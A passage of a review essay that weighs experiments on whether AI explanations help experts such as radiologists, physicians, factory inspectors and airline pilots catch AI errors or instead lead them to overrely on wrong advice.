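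Both groups received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explaining wrong advice is worse than leaving it unexplained. It also had no group working without AI, so accuracy may have been low on the cases with wrong advice partly because some of them were difficult anyway.

### Explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent case for any diagnosis, so they might persuade clinicians more than heatmaps do. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, Umerenkov and colleagues found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained substantial errors. Physicians may have agreed more often because they were better at recognising correct diagnoses. To check this, researchers have to report agreement with correct and incorrect diagnoses separately.

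*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 practising US radiologists, who had worked in medicine for nearly 14 years on average. The radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

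Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so about as often, 25% to 31% of the time depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate overall than the group with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses followed a wrong first item 63% to 80% of the time. Detailed reasoning therefore did not make experienced radiologists more likely to accept errors, but the list apparently did.

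The comparison is weakened because the prompts that produced the formats also changed GPT-4's answers. It was wrong on four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, on five with little or no explanation, and on seven with the list, if only its first item counts. The groups of radiologists therefore faced errors on partly different cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. But that restriction removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered, and an analysis of all cases that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Besides giving different reasons, the list names five options, and a physician who sees them may stop looking for others.

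Language models can also support their answers with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, including three residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a model's answer with passages from medical texts, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

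Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported the model's answer. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if they thought none did. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. The persuasion view predicts this pattern, and the differences were large among these practising specialists for both right and wrong advice.

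It does not prove that the citations caused the errors. Physicians judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. No group saw the answers without citations, and the figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. Following apparent support was also usually sensible. On the questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support and 66% when they did not. The physicians relied on a useful clue that sometimes failed, rather than accepting any answer with a reference attached.

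In a smaller experiment, the format of an explanation changed physicians' trust but not their accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 practising general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI. The AI was either more or less reliable, and it presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ranged from 3.0 out of 5 for tables to 4.2 for highlighted text, while accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 97.3%. The less reliable system lowered accuracy by only two points, from 97.5% to 95.5%.

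These doctors chose from three possible answers and were nearly always right, so there was little room for any explanation format to help or harm. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they noticed the AI's mistakes whatever the explanation looked like. Chu and colleagues also had no condition without explanations and did not report separate results for right and wrong advice. Their experiment shows that presentation can change what physicians think of a system, but we can learn little from it about overreliance.

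### Were the explanations simply poor?

Researchers who still expect explanations to protect experts can reply that these experiments used poor explanations. Sarah Jabbour drew a similar lesson from the Michigan results, saying in the University of Michigan's account that much work remained to develop tools that explain a model's particular decisions in a way clinicians can understand.

The variation between formats gives this reply some support. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed the AI's errors far more often when it gave a list of diagnoses than when it gave step-by-step reasoning. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who received wrong advice scored higher when the explanation cited prescribing rules than when it cited features of the patient's history, although that difference may be due to chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers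 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, researchers reported that these features made AI output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, including some of the same studies, they found that the format mattered, and that some formats added mental effort or led to overreliance. These counts do not measure the size of any effect, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations always mislead clinicians.

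However, fixing some of the flaws in an explanation would not help. Correcting factual errors, for example, can make the AI's wrong suggestions harder to catch. Kayser and colleagues asked three radiologists to rate how much correct information each explanation contained, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, factually correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with it. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and participants were more likely to accept the error when they saw its explanation, which the radiologists had rated highly. In another, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung but explained itself badly, and participants did better than with the suggestion alone.

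This result is less surprising given how the text was produced. The model first chose a finding, then wrote an explanation to fit it, in a style learned from real radiology reports. A wrong finding could therefore come with a professional description of something actually in the image.

An explanation may also fail to reveal what the model relied on. This was not the main problem with the Michigan heatmaps, some of which highlighted bone but left clinicians to work out why. The reply is stronger in this case, because a plain statement that the model was basing its answer on the patient's age might have worked where a coloured patch over bone did not, though the Michigan researchers did not test such a statement.

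The reply therefore rebuts the claim that explanations as such make experts accept more errors. It does not show that more accurate and more fluent explanations would protect them. It matters more whether the explanation looks worse to the user when the advice is wrong. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could test this. Researchers would pair both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

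## Second view: experts check explanations against what they know

When an AI highlights part of an X-ray to explain its diagnosis, a radiologist can judge whether that area shows a plausible sign of the disease, because she knows what pneumonia, a rib and a blood vessel look like. If it does, she has a reason to accept the diagnosis beyond the AI's past record. If the highlighted area is over the patient's shoulder, she has a reason to reject a diagnosis she might otherwise have accepted. Without an explanation, she can only compare the AI's answer, such as "pneumonia, 87%", with her own reading. A crowd worker doesn't have the knowledge to check the highlighted area and can only trust it.

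On this view, lay people followed the AI's wrong advice when it came with an explanation because they lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad reason. In the think-aloud experiment by Chen and colleagues, people used this kind of knowledge when they overruled the AI, and professionals should have more of it.

Under both this view and the persuasion view, explanations should make experts follow right advice more often, so a rise in *R*, accuracy when the AI is right, does not show which view is correct. The views differ on *W*, accuracy when the AI is wrong, which should fall if explanations persuade experts and rise if experts check the explanations.

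### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence that experts check explanations against what they know comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two preregistered experiments. Professionals did a task from their own jobs with either an AI score alone or the same score and a heatmap explaining it.

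The first took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample had been in their jobs for nearly 14 years on average. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from photographs, or about ten seconds a board. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect, such as a missing component or one fitted the wrong way round. Every worker saw a quality score from the AI, from 0 to 100, for each board. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. The researchers randomly assigned 26 workers to see heatmaps as well.

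In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, a nodule or mass that may be cancer. Seven of the X-rays did. All the radiologists saw a similar score, and 52 also saw heatmaps.

Because most boards and X-rays were normal, the percentage correct would be misleading. A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time and catch no defects. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of board equal weight:

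balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faultless boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

A worker who approves everything scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

The table gives the results for both experiments and for a third, in which Senoner and colleagues had lay people judge the circuit boards. Each judgement had only two possible answers, so *R* is the share of right predictions that people followed and *W* is the share of wrong predictions they overruled.

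| Participants and task | Support | Balanced accuracy | Followed right predictions (*R*) | Overruled wrong predictions (*W*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, circuit boards | Score only | 88.6% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, circuit boards | Score and heatmap | 96.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | Score only | 79.1% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | Score and heatmap | 83.8% | 82.1% | 50.8% |
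| Lay people, circuit boards | Score only | 81.4% | 92.9% | 65.8% |
| Lay people, circuit boards | Score and heatmap | 87.6% | 95.2% | 79.1% |

The factory workers did what the checking view predicts. Compared with workers who saw only the AI's score, those who also saw heatmaps followed more of its right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and both differences were statistically significant. Their balanced accuracy was 7.7 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). They caught 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the other group, and spent no longer on each board. Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. The main analysis left out six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmaps, and two others who performed very poorly. With all eight included, the gain is 8.1 points.

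However, the result for wrong predictions rests on only five of the 200 boards. The percentages correspond to 95 correct decisions out of 110 without heatmaps and 126 out of 130 with them, and different errors might have been harder to catch. By the earlier formula, heatmaps raised the plain percentage of correct decisions by about 5.2 points. Because the AI was so rarely wrong, only about 0.3 of those points came from overruling its errors.

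Trust hardly changed with heatmaps. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they could trust the system, the factory workers averaged 4.9 without heatmaps and 5.0 with them, and the radiologists averaged 3.9 without and 4.1 with.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The whole gain came from following the AI's correct predictions more often, since they overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions with heatmaps and 57.7% without.

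The rise in *R* and the fall in *W* match what the persuasion view predicts. The fall could be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only five X-rays and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. But these figures give no evidence that heatmaps helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong.

The gain was also confined to healthy patients. Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so their balanced accuracy scores imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 77% with them. Senoner and colleagues attribute the unchanged detection rate to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan. The AI was right about 40 of the 43 healthy X-rays, so radiologists who had been reporting too many lesions improved when they deferred to it more. They may have looked at the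 highlighted areas and satisfied themselves that nothing was there, or the heatmap may simply have made the AI's "no lesion" more reassuring, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Either way, the heatmaps helped on average. If the radiologists' *R* and *W* stayed the same, heatmaps would raise the percentage of correct decisions with any AI that is right more than about 42% of the time. Heatmaps helped less in some other imaging experiments, including the Michigan one, where they added 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the Michigan clinicians may have lost trust in the system because some of its models were deliberately biased.

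### Why a circuit board is easier to check

Every factory worker, with or without heatmaps, saw a picture of a faultless board beside the picture of the board they were inspecting, as is normal at Siemens. All good boards of one type look the same, so when the heatmap marked a connector, the worker could check whether that spot differed between the two pictures. This resembles tracing the route drawn through the maze in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment.

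Radiologists had no picture of a healthy chest to compare against, and one would not have helped much. Senoner and colleagues point out that chest X-rays of healthy patients can look very different from one another. A faint shadow may be a lesion or a place where a rib crosses a blood vessel. The heatmap can direct a radiologist to the shadow, but she still has to do the difficult part of the task, which is deciding what the shadow is.

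The two heatmaps also showed different things. The factory model learned from 200 pictures of faultless boards and scored each new board by how much it resembled them. Its heatmap coloured the areas that resembled them least, so it marked the kind of difference a worker would look for. According to the written guide to a similar circuit-board heatmap in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the colours show where the model detected an anomaly but not what type of defect it is. The worker could usually identify the type of defect by looking. The X-ray model learned from more than 224,000 labelled images, and its heatmap marked the regions that most influenced the prediction, whether or not they contained anything abnormal.

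These differences could plausibly explain the results, but this has not been tested. The AI was also wrong more often on the X-rays (10%) than on the boards (2.5%), and the two professions differ in many ways. A direct test would repeat the factory experiment without the reference picture for half the workers.

The experiment with lay people indirectly tests whether the reference picture makes the heatmap easy to check. If it does, people who know nothing about electronics should benefit from heatmaps too. Senoner and colleagues gave the same 200 boards to US online workers, 288 of whom completed the task with AI support and met the researchers' criteria. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, close to the factory workers' 7.7. With heatmaps, they overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 65.8% without.

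This doesn't fit well with the claim that explanations help experts because of what experts know. Someone with no training could use the heatmap in much the same way, because the information needed to check it was on the screen. Expertise mattered a great deal for overall performance, and factory workers without heatmaps scored slightly higher than lay people with them. But it is less clear that expertise made the heatmaps more useful.

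There is some evidence that the factory workers' knowledge helped them use the explanations. With heatmaps, the share of wrong predictions they accepted fell by more than three quarters, from 13.6% to 3.1%. Among lay people it fell by about two fifths, from 34.2% to 20.9%. The workers' gain in following right predictions was also about twice that of the lay people. But the two groups differed in more than knowledge. The lay people worked online for a fee and a performance bonus, while the factory workers received only their normal pay. Many lay recruits also dropped out, failed the tutorial or ran out of time, so those who remained were probably more careful than average.

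The factory result is therefore stronger evidence that checking helps than that expert knowledge helps. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they could easily compare the explanation with something reliable, which for the factory workers was a photograph. A radiologist has to rely on memory and training, and in this experiment that was not enough to raise *W*.

### When a right answer comes with a wrong explanation

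Checking an explanation is not quite the same as checking the answer, because an AI system can correctly report a fault while its heatmap marks the wrong place. A person who looks there and finds nothing wrong may reject a correct answer.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) created this situation on purpose in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Participants saw pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. A simulated AI first indicated whether it had found a fault. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed location. Everyone worked both with and without the boxes, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

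The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 people from a university participant pool each time. The second version was harder because it used only fractures, the fault people had found hardest to see, and better controlled because the lighting was identical on every bar. The table shows how often participants in that version made the wrong decision.

| What the AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
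|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault and marked it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Missed a real fault, so showed no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly passed an intact mould, so showed no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Across all the moulds, boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, largely because correct boxes were the most common case. The first version of the experiment showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

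The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, which showed how the misplaced boxes worsened their performance. When the box marked an intact bar, most people still looked at the rest of the mould, but less thoroughly. Participants searched it for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and their eyes landed on the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

The same habit did no harm when the AI raised a false alarm. People looked at the marked bar, saw that it was intact, searched the rest for about half as long as they otherwise would, and correctly passed the mould. So the participants checked the explanations rather than accepting them blindly, and they treated a bad explanation as evidence that the answer was wrong, which misled them when only the explanation was wrong.

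Neither view in its simple form predicts this. Persuasion should have made people more likely to accept the AI's correct report of a fault, and checking was supposed to raise *R* but lowered it when the box was misplaced. How much this matters in practice depends on how often a system is right but marks the wrong place. The chocolate experiment was designed so that this happened in 10% of trials. Müller and colleagues note that different heatmap methods can produce very different heatmaps for the same model, so some misplacement is likely in real systems too.

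The participants were not professional inspectors, who might know to keep looking beyond the marked box. But Müller and colleagues' review of older research suggests that professionals make the same mistake. In a mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, computer marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that patients who had cancer were free of it. Researchers have found similar effects in luggage screening and endoscopic surgery. In airport screening, such marks helped less experienced screeners most, and in a later mammography study they helped weaker readers but made the best ones worse. Most of this research compares marks with no computer help, so it shows that marks can mislead but not whether people would have done better with an unexplained answer from the computer.

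### Maintenance and plant operation

The Siemens experiment appears to be the only one with industrial professionals that isolates what an explanation adds to an AI's answer. Senoner and colleagues list no earlier one in their literature review. The lay version of their experiment and the two chocolate experiments bring the total for industrial inspection to four, and all four involve spotting faults in pictures.

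Research on machine maintenance has focused on building explanations and arguing for them. Predictive maintenance systems use sensor data to forecast when a machine will fail, so that technicians can repair it first. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey of 102 articles on explaining such forecasts, finds that many stress the need for users to trust the model. A 2023 paper with the same main title argues that the expected savings will not materialise if technicians distrust the system and second-guess its predictions.

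That argument assumes the predictions are right. If experts are supposed to check explanations against what they know, they should second-guess predictions, and a technician who stops doing so will also replace working parts when a prediction is wrong. Studies need to test whether explanations make technicians second-guess correct predictions less and wrong ones more, because measuring trust does not show this.

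*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three more realistic experiments on a related question, with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The experiments tested automation transparency, the principle that operators should be able to see directly what automated equipment is responsible for, what it is doing and what effects it has. This differs from explaining a recommendation, because the automation acts by itself and the display shows its activity.

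In the first two experiments, transparent displays for individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, improved the crews' performance. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures itself and had its own displays, but these did not improve performance. Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that transparency will help with automation that behaves like an agent. One possible reason is that an operator can check a single controller's state against other plant readings, whereas following a system through a whole procedure takes much more work. The experiments were not designed to test this possibility, but it fits the difference between the circuit boards and the X-rays.

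## Third view: experts need better support than explained recommendations

The persuasion view and the checking view both describe what experts do after an AI system gives them an answer and explains it. Other researchers doubt that explained answers are the right kind of help. Some would still have the system give answers, but would rely on thorough testing instead of explanations because they think testing protects patients better. Others want the system to give experts information without an answer, so that experts reach their own decision.

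### Testing the system instead of explaining each answer

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for testing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They accepted that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but did not accept that explanations can justify trusting it about one patient. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their reason was that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they fall back on intuition. For example, a clinician who recognises a kidney under a heatmap may wrongly assume that the model recognised it too.

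If this is right, expertise in reading scans doesn't solve the problem. Babic and colleagues, writing in *Science* the same year, called the resulting false impression "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. They argued that reasons produced after the fact reveal little about how a model works.

Supporters of testing often compare AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants because they work, although nobody fully understands how. London, a leading defender of this position, argues that opaque decisions are common in medicine and that rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain their results. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence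 explainability* (2025), and found no consensus and no trend over time.

Blackman and Veerapen think explanations are not strictly necessary. If a clinician has other information about the patient, she can weigh an unexplained recommendation against it. If she has none, she couldn't judge an explanation either and would have to rely on the system's test results. But their argument leaves out explanations that give her new information. In the Johns Hopkins experiment with chest X-rays, for example, physicians diagnosed a rib fracture more often when a box showed them where to look.

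They also argue that because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, the best explainable one can't outperform the best one overall. This is true, but it concerns the best algorithms that could exist, not the ones developers find. It also doesn't apply to a heatmap added to a finished model, because the heatmap doesn't change the model's accuracy. And a slightly less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if clinicians caught more of its errors.

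### The case for keeping clinical explanations

Cinà and colleagues reply that the kidney problem mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while items in a patient's record have a clear meaning. If an explanation shows that a prediction relied on body mass index and blood glucose, a clinician can ask whether those are sensible grounds. She might also notice that the system treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and discount its prediction for that patient. Clinicians could weigh an explanation alongside other evidence, as they already do when a scan suggests an infection but blood tests do not.

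There is little evidence for this so far. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, explanations of this kind did not help clinicians when the recommendations were wrong.

The reply is stronger on the limits of testing. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. AI systems are also sensitive to changes in their surroundings. Blackman and Veerapen quote a paper about a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but could not grade many images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. They answer that clinicians can anticipate such failures if developers describe how they built and tested the model. For example, a clinician can check whether the training data included people of her patient's age and ethnicity.

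Explanations could also prevent time being wasted on trials of bad models. One model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients intensive care. Developers who see such an error can correct the model before any clinician uses it. But Ghassemi and colleagues already accept this general use of explanations. The Michigan experiment also supports finding faults early. Breaking down test results by age would probably have exposed the age-biased model, whereas heatmaps shown during diagnosis came too late to help.

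*“Just” accuracy?* argues that accuracy is not enough when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources, because a fair procedure must also make its reasons public and let people challenge them. This could justify explanations even if they never improved a clinician's decisions.

### Support without a recommendation

Testing may show that a system is right for 90% of patients, but not which patients are in the other 10%. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, notes that an accuracy figure stays the same from one decision to the next. Someone who receives an unexplained recommendation therefore has only their own knowledge to judge it by. Miller doesn't think that explaining the recommendation is enough, because people tend to fixate on a recommendation once they see it.

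To illustrate the alternative, Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Only three of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks preferred Bluster, though most explained AI works like Bluster.

On this view, recommendations encourage backward reasoning, which starts from an answer and looks for facts that fit it. Forward reasoning starts from the facts and works towards an answer. A physician reasons backward if she reads the recommendation "pneumonia" and then finds a hazy patch to match. She reasons forward if she notes the patch, the fever and the blood results and then asks what could cause them.

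Miller calls his proposal evaluative AI and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists evidence for that diagnosis, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as its asymmetric shape. She can then examine the other two in the same way, and she makes the decision herself. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

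Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions by people who have time to explore their options. He concedes that it will probably take more effort and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, treats the extra effort as worthwhile where experts are accountable for the outcome.

Some of Miller's own evidence suggests that starting from an answer isn't always harmful. In a study by Rudolph that he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing people the evidence against an option, but it doesn't show that a tool has to withhold its recommendation.

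*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the proposal on 375 online participants in Germany. They read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared error, so lower was better. An estimate of 80% for someone who did earn more scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

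| What participants saw | Average error | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of its users opened the evidence on both sides for all four people. The evidence may also have been hard to use. It consisted of SHAP feature weights, which add up to the model's estimate, but participants without the recommendation saw the weights without the estimate.

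Kornowicz reports that Le and colleagues got a better result earlier in 2024. Their participants classified house prices from six features, and they made better decisions, without taking longer, when they saw evidence for several options. Neither experiment tests Miller's proposal well, because the proposal relies on knowledge that lay participants don't have.

### What pilots asked for

For some experts, finding the evidence is harder than weighing several hypotheses. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for pathologists, who struggle to find small tumours in very large images. The tool takes them to suspicious regions but doesn't show whether it classified those regions as cancer. The developers set it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in those regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

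One of the hardest decisions airline pilots make is a diversion, which means landing somewhere other than the planned destination. They may have to compare weather, runways, fuel and hospitals at several airports while also handling the emergency. Poor choices can be dangerous. The landing gear of Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 failed to retract fully after take-off from Crete, so the aircraft used more fuel than usual. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

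*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. The pilots wanted to know why a system suggested something, especially when they disagreed with it. But they worried more that AI would fail in complicated situations and add to their work at the worst moment.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed eight pilots two mock-ups of a tool for choosing where to divert a flight. One ranked nearby airports by criteria that the pilot had set. The other made no suggestions but flagged possible problems at each airport throughout the flight. Seven of the eight said they would use a system only if they could rely on it, and they did not want to wonder during an emergency whether it was right. One said that checking it would occupy him "more than making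 the decision myself".

Yet the same pilots did not intend to trust the tool blindly. Six said they would double-check it, and five said they would reach their own decision before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pilots want information they can fit into their own thinking and don't want to have to judge a machine. That is a problem for the checking view, because an explanation meant to reveal errors requires pilots to do so. But the interviews only partly support Miller's position, since seven pilots liked the ranking and five wanted a tool that combined both designs.

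### Four versions of a diversion tool

Zhang and colleagues then built the tool and tested it on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat at a flight simulator with realistic controls for an Airbus A320 and had the tool on a tablet. It showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

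- **Recommendations.** After an emergency began, the tool ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could change the criteria.
- **Continuous hints.** The table was available from the start of the flight, with highlights on possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency, the highlights changed to suit it. A crosswind that is normally harmless might turn red after an engine failure, for instance. The tool never recommended an airport.
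- **Both.** Pilots had the hints during normal flight and recommendations once an emergency began.
- **Neither.** Pilots saw a plain table, without highlights or recommendations, and only after an emergency began.

All pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order, thinking aloud. Four other pilots had helped to refine the scenarios beforehand.

In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva for London. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with good facilities. The researchers wanted this recommendation to be sensible so that pilots would begin to trust the system. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle.

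In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich. The tool favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected pilots to object, because the pilots who helped with the scenarios had preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table, mostly because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. So the scenario showed little about how pilots treat advice they dislike.

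The third scenario began about an hour before landing in Hamburg, when a power cut closed the airport. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the tool took no account of traffic. Every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and many would head for Hanover. The researchers based the scenario on a real closure in which Hanover had filled up. One of the pilots interviewed in 2023 had landed at an airport on the way for this reason. Berlin was a good choice, although the researchers had given it slightly worse weather to make Hanover more tempting.

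### The recommendation to land at Hanover

Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot's choice of Hanover as overreliance if the pilot hadn't considered traffic. If a pilot offered to ask air traffic control about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of space.

| Version of the tool | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
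| Neither | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations alone were six times as likely to overrely as those with the plain table. The difference was statistically significant in a test that assumed AI could only increase overreliance (*p* = 0.02), and it is still significant without that assumption (*p* ≈ 0.04). But with so few pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.

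The experiment does not establish that continuous hints protect pilots. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the plain table. In a direct comparison with recommendations alone, the lower count for the combined version could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.3), as could the difference for hints alone (*p* ≈ 0.6). The plain table may also look better than it was, because two of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with it never mentioned traffic and preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as being closer.

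Even so, the result is a problem for the checking view, because these pilots probably knew enough to reject Hanover. Pilots who helped design the scenarios mentioned the traffic unprompted, as did most pilots with the plain table. The researchers had also told everyone that the AI ignored anything not in the table. Most pilots with recommendations still overlooked the traffic, and the highlights couldn't draw their attention to it. This kind of explanation shows which factors affected the answer but doesn't show important ones the system left out.

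Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, and both had ignored the tool's suggestions and generated their own options. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that forward reasoning helped them. Thinking of the traffic first could also have given them a good reason to ignore the suggestions.

Hints could mislead pilots too. The tool highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways or didn't mention them, but many who saw the highlights found them hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one, who had looked at Hanover for that reason. Selected evidence can therefore also steer people towards a poor choice, although Miller argues that they can't overrely on a recommendation they never receive.

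Every recommendation came with highlights, so the experiment cannot show whether unexplained recommendations would have misled fewer pilots. Only one recommendation was clearly poor. All but two of the pilots were first officers, and each flew alone, whereas an airline crew has two pilots who check each other's decisions. A captain or a colleague might have thought of the traffic.

The tool also did not use machine learning. It ranked airports by a weighted sum of scores that the researchers had tuned by hand. Zhang and colleagues argue that pilots would still have found it hard to work out why an airport ranked where it did, because there were so many criteria. But the highlights showed criteria that the system actually used, which explanations for machine learning models do not always do.

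### Decision time and pilots' opinions

Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with hints. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided sooner than those with the plain table, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. The 85-second difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the medical emergency, pilots with both recommendations and hints decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was also not significant (*p* = 0.07). Decision times in the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, did not differ significantly.

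The pilots' spoken reasoning suggests why the combination may have helped in the medical emergency. Many of those with both kinds of help had already settled on Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw the recommendation without this preparation had to check it first. But the benefit depended on preparing for the right event. In the Hamburg scenario, most had planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, and those plans did not help when the destination closed.

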